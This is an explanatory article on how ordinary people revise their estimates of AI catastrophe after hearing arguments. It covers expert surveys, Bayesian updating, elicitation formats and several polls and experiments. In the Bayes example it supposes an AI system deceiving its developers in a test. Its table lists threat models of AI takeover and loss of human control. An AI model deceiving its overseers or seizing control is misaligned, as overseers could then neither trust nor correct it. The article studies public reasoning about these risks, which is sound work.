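# How laypeople change their minds after hearing arguments about the dangers of advanced AI

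## What counts as updating well on a risk that has not happened

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Specialists mostly debated it among themselves until 2023, when prominent researchers and the heads of AI companies began warning the public. Psychologists, pollsters and forecasting researchers have since measured how ordinary people respond. In a typical study, people estimate how likely a catastrophe is, see an argument, and then estimate again. The change in their estimate is called an update.

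It is easy to measure how much a person updated but much harder to judge whether they updated well. A teacher can tell whether a student radiologist is improving by comparing the student's readings with biopsies, but estimates of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way. If the catastrophe happens, perhaps nobody will be left to check who foresaw it, and ten years without one would not refute a person who gave it a 10% chance. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, describes this difficulty in the title of his essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026). So when a layperson's estimate rises from 5% to 20% after a lecture, we can't tell from the two numbers alone whether that person learned something or fell for a good speaker.

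### Expert opinion as a yardstick

While the outcome is unknown, a layperson's new estimate is hard to judge by whether it moved closer to expert opinion, because experts disagree widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who puts it at effectively zero.

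The best-known attempt to find the middle of that range is a survey from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey randomly assigned each researcher one of three wordings of the extinction question. "Disempowerment" below is short for the survey's phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

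| Event the researcher had to judge | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In the first row, the mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of those answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

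Critics doubted that the respondents represented the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take the survey and objected to its framing. Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted took part. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the invitation did not mention risk, and that researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. That is a good reply to the charge that worried people were overrepresented. But Grace calls the forecasts themselves inconsistent across wordings and says they are best treated as rough estimates. She also notes that some respondents wrote in fears other than literal extinction, so the 5% covers a mixture of outcomes.

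The 2023 figures are out of date, given how far AI has advanced since. AI Impacts ran another survey round in 2024 but had not released the results when Grace wrote the FAQ in October 2025. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, has newer numbers from a survey round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and forecasters estimated the risk assuming either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert gives such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These numbers are not directly comparable with the 5% from 2023, which was an estimate for extinction. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers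 sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that a more recent survey had found more than half of AI researchers in favour of slowing or stopping frontier development. People can hold that view about policy whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

Experts' estimates of AI risk are also not consistently higher or lower than the public's. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 35% among the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares how 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated 71 scenarios. The experts rated the scenarios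 as more likely, but also less risky and more beneficial. A layperson who moved toward the experts would have to raise their estimate of the chance of a disaster and lower their ratings of how risky the scenarios are.

Two people can also agree on "10%" and mean different things by it. Inside an AI laboratory, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained, whereas hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

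### The arithmetic of an update

Even without knowing the right probability, one can say how far a given piece of evidence should move a person who starts from a given estimate. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability that governs this, is easiest to use in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Then an AI system deceives its developers in a test. If such deception is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not, the ratio is 2, the new odds are 2 to 19, and the new probability is 2/21, about 9.5%. If such deception were almost as common in safe worlds, with a ratio of 1.2, the odds would become 1.2 to 19 and the probability about 5.9%. A ratio of 1 would leave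 the estimate at 5%.

The odds form of Bayes' rule separates two sources of disagreement that are often confused in arguments about AI risk. People may start from different odds, or they may read the same evidence differently. Two people who both accept a likelihood ratio of 2 will end at 9.5% and 67% if they began at 5% and 50%, and neither has made a mistake in updating. Moving someone from 5% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, which a leaflet is unlikely to provide.

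### When a persuasive argument is weak evidence

Laypeople who can check the steps of an argument may learn something directly about AI. Otherwise, they have mainly learned that someone has made a persuasive case, and they need to consider how likely that would be if the conclusion were false.

How far a persuasive argument should move someone depends on how likely it was to persuade them even if the danger is not real. As an invented example, suppose two people at a lecture both start out thinking there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. One is a layperson who has a 95% chance of being persuaded if it is real. If it is not, her chance is still 80%, because clever people have defended many false prophecies and she knows that she cannot spot the flaw. She is only about 1.2 times as likely to be persuaded if the danger is real (0.95/0.80), so she should move from 5% to 5.9%. The other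 knows the field and would catch the flaw in half of the false cases that would persuade her. His chance of being persuaded is also 95% if the danger is real but only 40% if it is not, a ratio of about 2.4, so he should move from 5% to 11%.

On the same figures, her estimate should drop to 1.3% if she finds the lecture unpersuasive, because the ratio is then 0.05/0.20, or a quarter. Weighted by how likely each result is, her two possible new estimates average 5%, the estimate she began with. This holds for any consistent set of numbers, so nobody can rationally expect a lecture to make them more worried on average. An audience whose estimates rise after persuasive lectures but don't fall after unpersuasive ones is not weighing evidence.

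Hearing the same argument a second time should not change a person's estimate, because they already know the argument exists, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.2, have a combined ratio of 1.44 and raise an estimate of 5% to about 7%.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander named the habit of discounting arguments one cannot check. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on. He stopped trusting these reactions after reading other cranks, whose theories were as convincing as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false. Alexander concluded that his sense of being convinced about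 ancient history carried no information, and that the correct Bayesian response was to ignore it and keep his prior. He thinks most people are wise to treat most strange conclusions this way, because otherwise any smooth talker could argue them into anything.

A layperson who hears a strong case for AI doom and still puts its probability at 5% may be reasoning perfectly well, so a small update in an experiment may not be a sign of stubbornness.

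But this habit has drawbacks. Alexander writes that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. Overall he calls the habit "a pretty useful social safety valve most of the time". Another drawback is that a person who gives every argument a ratio of 1 cannot be warned about anything, including real dangers whose first signs only specialists can recognize. That person's prior may also be poorly founded, since it came perhaps from films or from what friends find silly, which are no better sources than a lecture.

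I would add that Alexander's escape route is partly closed here.

A layperson who wants to defer to experts on AI catastrophe has to decide which ones, whereas on ancient history they could defer to professors of archaeology, who broadly agree.

### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman addressed that problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He argues that a novice who cannot judge experts' technical claims directly can look at five other kinds of evidence. Each is difficult to apply to AI in some way.

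A novice who cannot verify the experts' premises can still notice, as they argue, whether one side keeps answering objections while the other changes the subject. Goldman thought this gave some indirect support to the side that answers, though it may only show who debates better.

A layperson can also count how many experts take each side. Goldman warned that numbers matter only so far as the experts think independently. A hundred disciples who repeat whatever their teacher believes add nothing to the teacher's opinion. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* objected that the organisers had chosen respondents partly because they already agreed with a cluster of ideas, and had sent them memos from central members of that cluster beforehand. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, against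 0% to 70% for the human researchers. He thinks the models probably echo what people have written, including published expert polls. If so, a layperson who hears "about 10%" from three chatbots has not heard three independent opinions. Expert concern may also carry little weight with the public, since citing expert opinion did not raise estimates in an experiment on 570 Americans.

Credentials are Goldman's third kind of evidence, but an AI expert's credentials may not show familiarity with the arguments about risk. Field found that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources or their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. They could be less concerned because they have not come across the arguments, or it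 could be that people who already find the arguments plausible are the ones who go on to study them, and Field's result fits both explanations.

Researchers who build AI for a living have an interest in thinking it safe, while campaigners and authors have an interest in thinking it dangerous. A novice has little means of judging how strongly these interests affect their views.

Goldman thought track records were the most promising way for novices to judge experts. A novice who cannot follow the calculations behind an eclipse forecast can still see whether the eclipse happens. After enough correct forecasts, she has good reason to trust the astronomer on matters she will never be able to check. Nobody has such a record on AI catastrophe, and skilled forecasters and domain experts still disagreed widely after debating the question for weeks. However, there are track records on smaller questions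 about AI.

### Calibration, and what can stand in for it

Calibration is a match between how probable someone says things are and how often they happen. A strict test takes all the occasions on which a person said 10%, checks whether the event happened about a tenth of the time, and does the same for 20%, 30% and so on. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, and a single estimate of a single event is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

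A score on a single event cannot show which of two forecasters judged the risk better. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A 5% forecast of catastrophe scores 0.0025 if there is no catastrophe and 0.9025 if there is one, while a 20% forecast scores 0.04 or 0.64. Which forecaster ranks higher therefore depends entirely on whether the catastrophe happens. Good forecasting also takes more than calibration, because someone who always forecasts the long-run average is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the case at hand.

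No experiment can therefore show that a message left people better calibrated about AI catastrophe. Before any outcome is known, researchers can check five substitutes for calibration.

The test closest to the theory of updating is whether people can tell strong arguments from weak ones. A researcher can give half the participants a sound argument and the other half one with a planted error or a conclusion that does not follow. If both groups become equally worried, they are responding to something other than the quality of the reasoning, perhaps the tone. The test's weakness is that someone has to decide which arguments are strong, and people who disagree about AI risk disagree about that too.

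Consistency across formats is easier to check because it requires no view about AI. The elicitation format, meaning the way a researcher collects an answer, such as a text box, a slider or a choice of ranges, can change the answer. In the 2023 survey, experts were inconsistent as a group. Loss of control over AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet researchers gave a median of 10% for the narrower event and 5% for the broader one. Grace discusses a far larger gap found by Karger and colleagues (2023), who showed one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". That group's extinction probabilities were almost a million times lower. Grace notes that, to her knowledge, this result has been found only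 once, and that nobody knows which format gets closer to what people believe. Still, if format can matter this much, a three-point rise on a slider seems like weak evidence that someone has changed their mind.

Short-run forecasts can be scored. In the spring of 2026, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* predicted the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. These forecasts can be checked when the year ends. If a message about AI risk made people better at questions like this one, that would be some evidence that it had taught them something about AI. The evidence would be indirect,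 because someone who predicts next year's software well may still judge the risk of extinction badly.

Confidence should also stay in proportion to knowledge. A newcomer who has spent an hour on the subject may reasonably change her estimate, but she has good reason to hold the new one loosely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found that confidence rose most among attendees who had known little beforehand, and that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident as well. Kestin and Soares interpret this as genuine belief updating. It could equally be overconfidence, and confidence ratings alone cannot show which it is.

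The last substitute is persistence, the share of an immediate change that remains at a later follow-up. A change that vanishes within a week was probably a mood, or an answer given to suit the occasion. But persistence doesn't prove that someone updated well, since people hold on to false beliefs for decades.

### How the studies measure change

Most of the evidence on laypeople comes from a few standard designs. In one of these, the pre/post design, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after a message. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones makes small changes easier to detect. But people's answers may also change because they saw the news between the two surveys, or because answering the questions once set them thinking.

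A control group deals with much of this. Researchers randomly assign some participants to receive no message, or an unrelated one, and subtract that group's change from the change among people who received the message. If estimates rise by 8 points among people who read a warning and by 3 points among people who read about gardening, the warning accounts for about 5 points. Kestin and Soares had no control group, so we can't make this correction to the rise they measured.

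Subtraction does not remove demand effects, which are changes in an answer made to please the researcher or fit the occasion. Someone who has just read a warning, unlike someone who has read the gardening article, can guess what the researcher hopes to see. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates, and anonymous polling reduces that pressure but does not eliminate it. Researchers can reduce demand effects further by hiding the study's purpose, or by asking again weeks later in a survey that seems unrelated.

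Studies often report effect sizes in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. Dividing a change by the standard deviation allows comparisons between studies that used different scales. The researchers' answers to the first wording in the 2023 survey had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so a shift of 5 points would be an effect of about 0.2. In a group with a standard deviation of only 10 points, the same shift would be an effect of 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

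Changes in percentage points or standard deviations do not correspond neatly to the weight of evidence. If one person's estimate rises from 5% to 10%, the implied likelihood ratio is about 2.1, while if another's rises from 50% to 55%, it is only about 1.2. The average gain is 5 points, although the first person treated the message as much stronger evidence than the second did.

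## Short arguments shown to 570 Americans

In 2024, Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, and Nathan Young asked people for a probability, showed them an argument that AI threatens humanity, and asked again. They had written up a list of such arguments and wanted to know whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade other people. The results, reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), confused them enough that they ran four rounds, with about 570 Americans in all and 500 in the main round. Grace calls the study a "small and scrappy poll" without careful analysis or error checking, so its numbers need more caution than those of a formal experiment.

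Participants first estimated how likely it is that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, wrote what they thought of it and estimated the probability again. Because the question assumes that very advanced AI is built and includes disempowerment, answers should be higher than for a question about extinction alone.

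AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) sets out ten of the arguments in two to four short steps each. The eleventh was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants saw it under the same introduction as the others, which presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. The table gives each argument's claim and its approximate place in Grace and Young's ranking of how much the arguments raised estimates.

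| Argument | Claim | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to bring about a future that most others would find catastrophic | 1–3 |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands | 1–3 |
| Loss of control via speed | AI may make events move too fast for humans to steer them | 1–3 |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so an AI with abilities superior to ours will dominate us | 4–6 |
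| Competent non-aligned agents | Humans will build highly capable AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare | 4–6 |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it decides better, and so lose control of the future | 4–6 |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand the mechanisms inside AI systems, so powerful ones may do catastrophic unintended harm | 7–10 |
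| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition, which can produce outcomes that nobody wants | 7–10 |
| Large impacts | AI will change society enormously, and large changes tend to bring large risks | 7–10 |
| Music (control) | AI may contribute substantially to music production | 9 |
| Expert opinion | The people best placed to judge often put a substantial probability on catastrophe | 11 |

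### How far people moved

Before reading anything, participants gave fairly high estimates, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. In the main round, 65% gave the same estimate afterwards, 20% gave a higher one and 15% gave a lower one. Among people who read a real argument, the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. A rise from 24% to 25.3% implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.07, less than the 1.2 justified for the layperson in the invented lecture example.

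Many participants had presumably already heard that machines could be dangerous, so changing their minds only slightly after reading a few sentences was not obviously a mistake.

Even the direction of the overall change is uncertain. Out of 500 people, about 100 (20%) raised their estimates and about 75 (15%) lowered them. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time. The ranking of individual arguments is even less certain, because only about 45 people read each one. An argument that would raise the estimates of 20% of all Americans could easily raise those of 10% or 30% in a group that small.

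### The round with counterarguments

In the first round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 did not change. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 80 tries. Many of those who lowered their estimates also said they had found the argument fairly compelling, which was what first confused Grace and Young. When they removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, estimates rose overall, and they concluded that the counterarguments had caused the fall. That seems likely, but they were comparing separate polls, and nobody randomly assigned participants to see the counterarguments or not.

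One reader called it "embarrassing (as a human)" that counterarguments could reverse the effect so easily, but that may be too harsh. Someone who has seen a few films about killer robots already knows roughly what the worry is, but may never have heard the objections to it. One objection on the list is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and yet have not clearly dominated them, which casts doubt on the idea that a smarter "species" must take over. For such a person, only the objection is new evidence, so they are right to lower their estimate of the danger, and it also makes sense for them to rate the argument itself as fairly compelling.

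Another possible explanation is that people were swayed by whatever they had read last. Most arguments ended with two or three counterarguments, which went unanswered. The same reader suggested adding a reply to each, but Grace and Young did not try this. At the public event that Kestin and Soares studied, discussion followed the talk and estimates rose, so hearing objections does not always lower estimates. Showing some participants strong objections and others weak ones would help distinguish between the two explanations.

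### Why people found an argument about music compelling

The control argument ranked third out of eleven for how compelling participants found it, but third from last for raising their estimates. Grace thought the result weakened the hope that people find arguments more compelling than random noise.

The rating question may be partly responsible. Participants rated how compelling the argument was, without being told to judge it as an argument for catastrophe. The claim that AI will contribute to music production is plausible, and a participant could fairly rate it highly without becoming more worried. The ratings also differed little, with all eleven arguments averaging between 2 and 3 out of 5. If individual ratings typically varied by about a point, then with 45 readers per argument, chance would commonly shift an average by 0.15, enough to reorder arguments this close together.

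Changes in probability seem to have tracked the quality of the arguments better than the ratings did. Grace and Young thought that black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics and the music control were the weakest of the eleven, and all four finished in the bottom five by change in probability. A random order would put them all there about 1.5% of the time. They named the four in the same write-up as the results, so there is no record that they predicted this. Still, it is some evidence that the public responded to the quality of the arguments, though the ratings suggest otherwise.

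There was still a lot of noise in the responses. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%, writing that most people expect the technology to turn out well. No argument can justify a drop to exactly 0%, because that requires a likelihood ratio of zero, which means believing that nobody could ever have made the argument in a world where the danger is real.

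The headline rise of 1.3 points is the raw change among people who read the real arguments. Grace and Young did not subtract the change in the control group, who read about music.

### Why citing experts did worst

Expert opinion, which campaigners often cite to justify concern about extinction, did the least of any argument in the poll to raise estimates. Only 45 people read that argument, so the result may be due to chance. The reader who commented on the counterarguments proposed another explanation. The argument, as this reader quotes it, was that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, while the median participant had started at 11%. The reader guessed that people first state a probability higher than the one they really hold and then shift it toward the expert figure.

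The second half of this explanation does not depend on the first. Someone who sincerely believes the risk is 11% and then learns that experts estimate 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate. The expert argument was presented as a reason to worry, but it was reassuring to most participants, so those who lowered their estimates may have been updating sensibly.

The evidence that people overstate their probabilities is weaker. The reader argued that the world would look quite different if the median person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. But participants had estimated the chance of either extinction or disempowerment, and only if humanity builds very advanced AI. People can also believe in a danger without acting on it, as smokers do.

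If participants were drawn toward the expert figure, those who began below 5% should have raised their estimates after reading the expert argument. AI Impacts has published the data needed to check this, though very few of the 45 people who read that argument would qualify. A stronger test would be to show different groups different expert figures, such as 5% and 40%, and see whether their estimates moved apart.

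A pilot study by Noah Wilson (2025) offers a faint hint in the same direction. He gave 100 Americans one of four texts about AI risk and asked how their concern had changed. One text reported that most AI researchers surveyed saw at least a 5% chance of human extinction or another catastrophic outcome. It ranked above an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally, which came last. This is what one would expect if the 5% figure had been lowering estimates, because a question about concern involves no estimate that people could move toward 5%. However, the differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance.

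### Sliders, buttons and text boxes

Participants in the AI Impacts poll gave their probabilities by typing into a text box, moving a slider, or clicking a button for a range such as 5–25%. The format affected both their initial estimates and how often they changed them.

People who answered with buttons gave substantially lower initial estimates than those who typed a number into a text box. Young suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable, and Grace agrees. People using a text box have to come up with a number unaided, and someone who means "quite unlikely" may well type 10. Young's explanation fits the result, but if he is right, the buttons may have led some people to give estimates lower than they really believed.

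People who answered with sliders changed their answers much more often, in both directions. Grace attributes this to the difficulty of hitting the same point on a slider twice if you don't remember the number. These accidental changes should move about as many people up as down, so they add noise and inflate the share of people who appear to have changed their minds, but have little effect on the average.

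People who answered with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who used text boxes. This is surprising because the buttons should have hidden small updates. Someone who believes 10% has to rise to 25% before a different button becomes correct, which takes a likelihood ratio of 3. Some people may have started close to the edge of a range, and others may have clicked again without recalling their first choice.

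Buttons also distort the size of a change. Grace and Young converted each range into a single number, roughly its geometric mean (the square root of the two ends multiplied together), so 5–25% became about 11% and 1–5% became about 2%. If a person's belief fell from 5.5% to 4.5%, it would count as a 9-point drop, seven times the average rise the arguments produced.

### Counting only the people who became more worried

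An older and more optimistic study has a related problem. In early 2023, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of existential risks, tested real news items on American and Dutch adults in ten surveys of 50 people each. The Observatory's *Paper Summary* lists the material, which included a video of Elon Musk, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning, articles from Salon and Vox, and two from the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

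Before and after the item, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century, in order of probability, and estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause it in that time. More than 90% of people do not mention AI or robots in their first list, and typically name climate change, an asteroid or a pandemic.

Georgiadis counted a media item as effective for a person who ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. By this measure, the items were effective for between 26% and 64% of people, with an average of 40%. On the percentage question, she counted every rise as an effect and grouped falls with unchanged answers as "no effect".

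In the first round of the AI Impacts poll, 7 of the 40 participants (17.5%) raised their estimates, but three times as many lowered them. In the main round, 20% raised theirs. If Grace and Young had counted only the increases, a text that made people less worried on balance would have scored almost as well as one that made them slightly more worried.

The Observatory had no control group, which would have shown how many people give a higher number the second time even without reading a warning. If 20% did, only the excess over 20% could be attributed to the warning. The list question is especially vulnerable, since people who have just read that AI could end humanity can recall it a few minutes later whether or not they believe it. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a report on its later polls, the Observatory describes its measurement method as rough. Some participants did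 not take all the questions seriously, and some of their answers contradicted each other.

The average estimate is a better measure because it includes people whose estimates fell. It rose from 13.5% to 20.3% across all 500 participants, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, compared with 1.07 in the AI Impacts poll. A news video or full article may well persuade better than a few lines of text, particularly when it features a famous physicist. But the Observatory asked a different question, a year earlier, of people who had just watched or read something obviously meant to alarm them. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from persuasion and how much from demand effects.

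Comparisons between items are more reliable, because any effect of asking the questions twice applies to every item and largely cancels out. Videos raised estimates more than articles did, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. In the Observatory's follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, the share of people whose awareness increased ranged from about 30% for a Fox News item to 52% for one from The Economist. Some groups had as few as 50 people, so that gap is suggestive at best.

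Wilson's study has more serious problems. He reports that 79% of participants became more concerned after about three minutes of reading, and he concludes that brief educational material can easily shift public opinion. But he had no control group and did not measure concern beforehand. Participants reported their own change after reading a text clearly meant to raise their concern, and the first 20 were his friends and family. In the AI Impacts poll, where people had to give a new number, only 20% gave a higher one.

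### Two per cent or one in 30 million

All these studies assume that a stated percentage roughly reflects a belief. The strongest evidence against that comes from a survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 to see whether experts and superforecasters could persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they mostly failed to do so in four months of discussion. For comparison, the researchers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the public, whose median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

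The huge drop that Grace discusses came when the researchers asked the same people again, this time for answers in the form "1 in X". The page listed ten reference points, including death by lightning, a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

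For AI, the second answer is about 600,000 times lower than the first. To produce that change, an argument would need to provide evidence 600,000 times more likely if AI is safe than if it is dangerous. These people had only seen a list of unlikely events and a different answer box, which taught them nothing about AI.

The public's answer of 1 in 30 million is not reliable evidence of what people believe. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, who led the research, describes a follow-up in which the researchers removed the lowest reference points from the list. Several people then chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to convey that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, their answer only ranks AI extinction among the least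 likely events on whichever list they see.

Percentages can be just as imprecise. Karger recalls an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15%. An earlier survey of ordinary Americans, described by Rethink Priorities (2024), found a median near 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. The tournament's graduates, also answering in percentages, gave 2% to much the same question, though they may have differed from the survey's respondents in education and many other ways.

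The survey also cannot show why the estimates collapsed, because the researchers changed several things at once: they added the examples, switched the answer from a percentage to odds, and asked people a second time. Research on risk communication gives some reason to think that the odds format matters by itself. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", although the two are equal. Someone who wants to express the same level of worry in odds would therefore have to pick a lower probability. The same review advises communicators not to compare "1 in X" figures with different values of X, but the list of reference points required people to do that. Neither effect seems anywhere near large enough to explain a factor of 600,000, so the examples probably caused most of the drop.

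Reference points can also help people estimate risks. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to guess the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she revised her guess to about 1 in 70,000, close to the roughly 1 in 50,000 he believed was correct. This is only one guess, and Karger does not claim that examples help on average. His team was testing that on rare events with known frequencies, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others. Past deaths give a base rate for lightning and bee stings, but there is no comparable base rate for extinction. Karger calls the leap from one to the other very hard to understand.

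## Randomised reading experiments on extinction warnings

Rating a danger from 1 to 10 avoids some of the trouble with percentages, because people don't have to choose between one in fifty and one in 30 million. Two larger studies used ratings and randomly assigned people to read different texts about AI. The first tested the complaint that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing.

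### The distraction hypothesis

In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to dispute it. Such critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation, and that this suits technology companies.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) uses survey data to test the complaint that extinction warnings distract people from AI's immediate harms. If they do, people who have just read such warnings should be less concerned about those harms than people who have not.

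The two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all, and nobody took part in more than one.

| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 Americans |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 Americans |

In each experiment, three groups each read five headlines with their opening text, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were all about existential threats for one group, immediate harms for another and AI's benefits for the third. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times to keep the style uniform.

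Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. For "capability", they rated how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem. For "likelihood", they rated how likely the outcome is within ten years, and for "impact", how significant it would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi added the last two measures after the first experiment, when they realised that the capability question may mix likelihood with impact.

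### What the headlines changed

The table shows how the ratings of people who read extinction headlines differed from the control group's. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, we should expect three or four p-values to fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance, so the adjusted p-values correct for the number of tests.

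| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
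| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Ten-year likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The warnings made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both experiments that used that scale. On the ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which is proportionally smaller. A rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale, which spans four points, is equivalent to about 0.56 on the ten-point scale, which spans nine. The answer format matters here too, though much less than it did for the forecasters' "1 in X" question.

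This does not show that people came to think extinction more probable. Of the three questions, the one about likelihood comes closest to measuring probability, but the article's main text gives no figure for how the warnings affected the rated likelihood of existential harm. Someone can read five alarming headlines, conclude that AI could in principle do terrible things, and still think it almost certainly won't.

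Concern about immediate harms rose in six of the seven comparisons in the table, though only the rise in the first experiment remains statistically significant after the adjustment. Extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability for immediate harm by roughly half to two-thirds as much as its perceived capability for existential harm, so part of their effect seems to have been to make AI look more dangerous in general.

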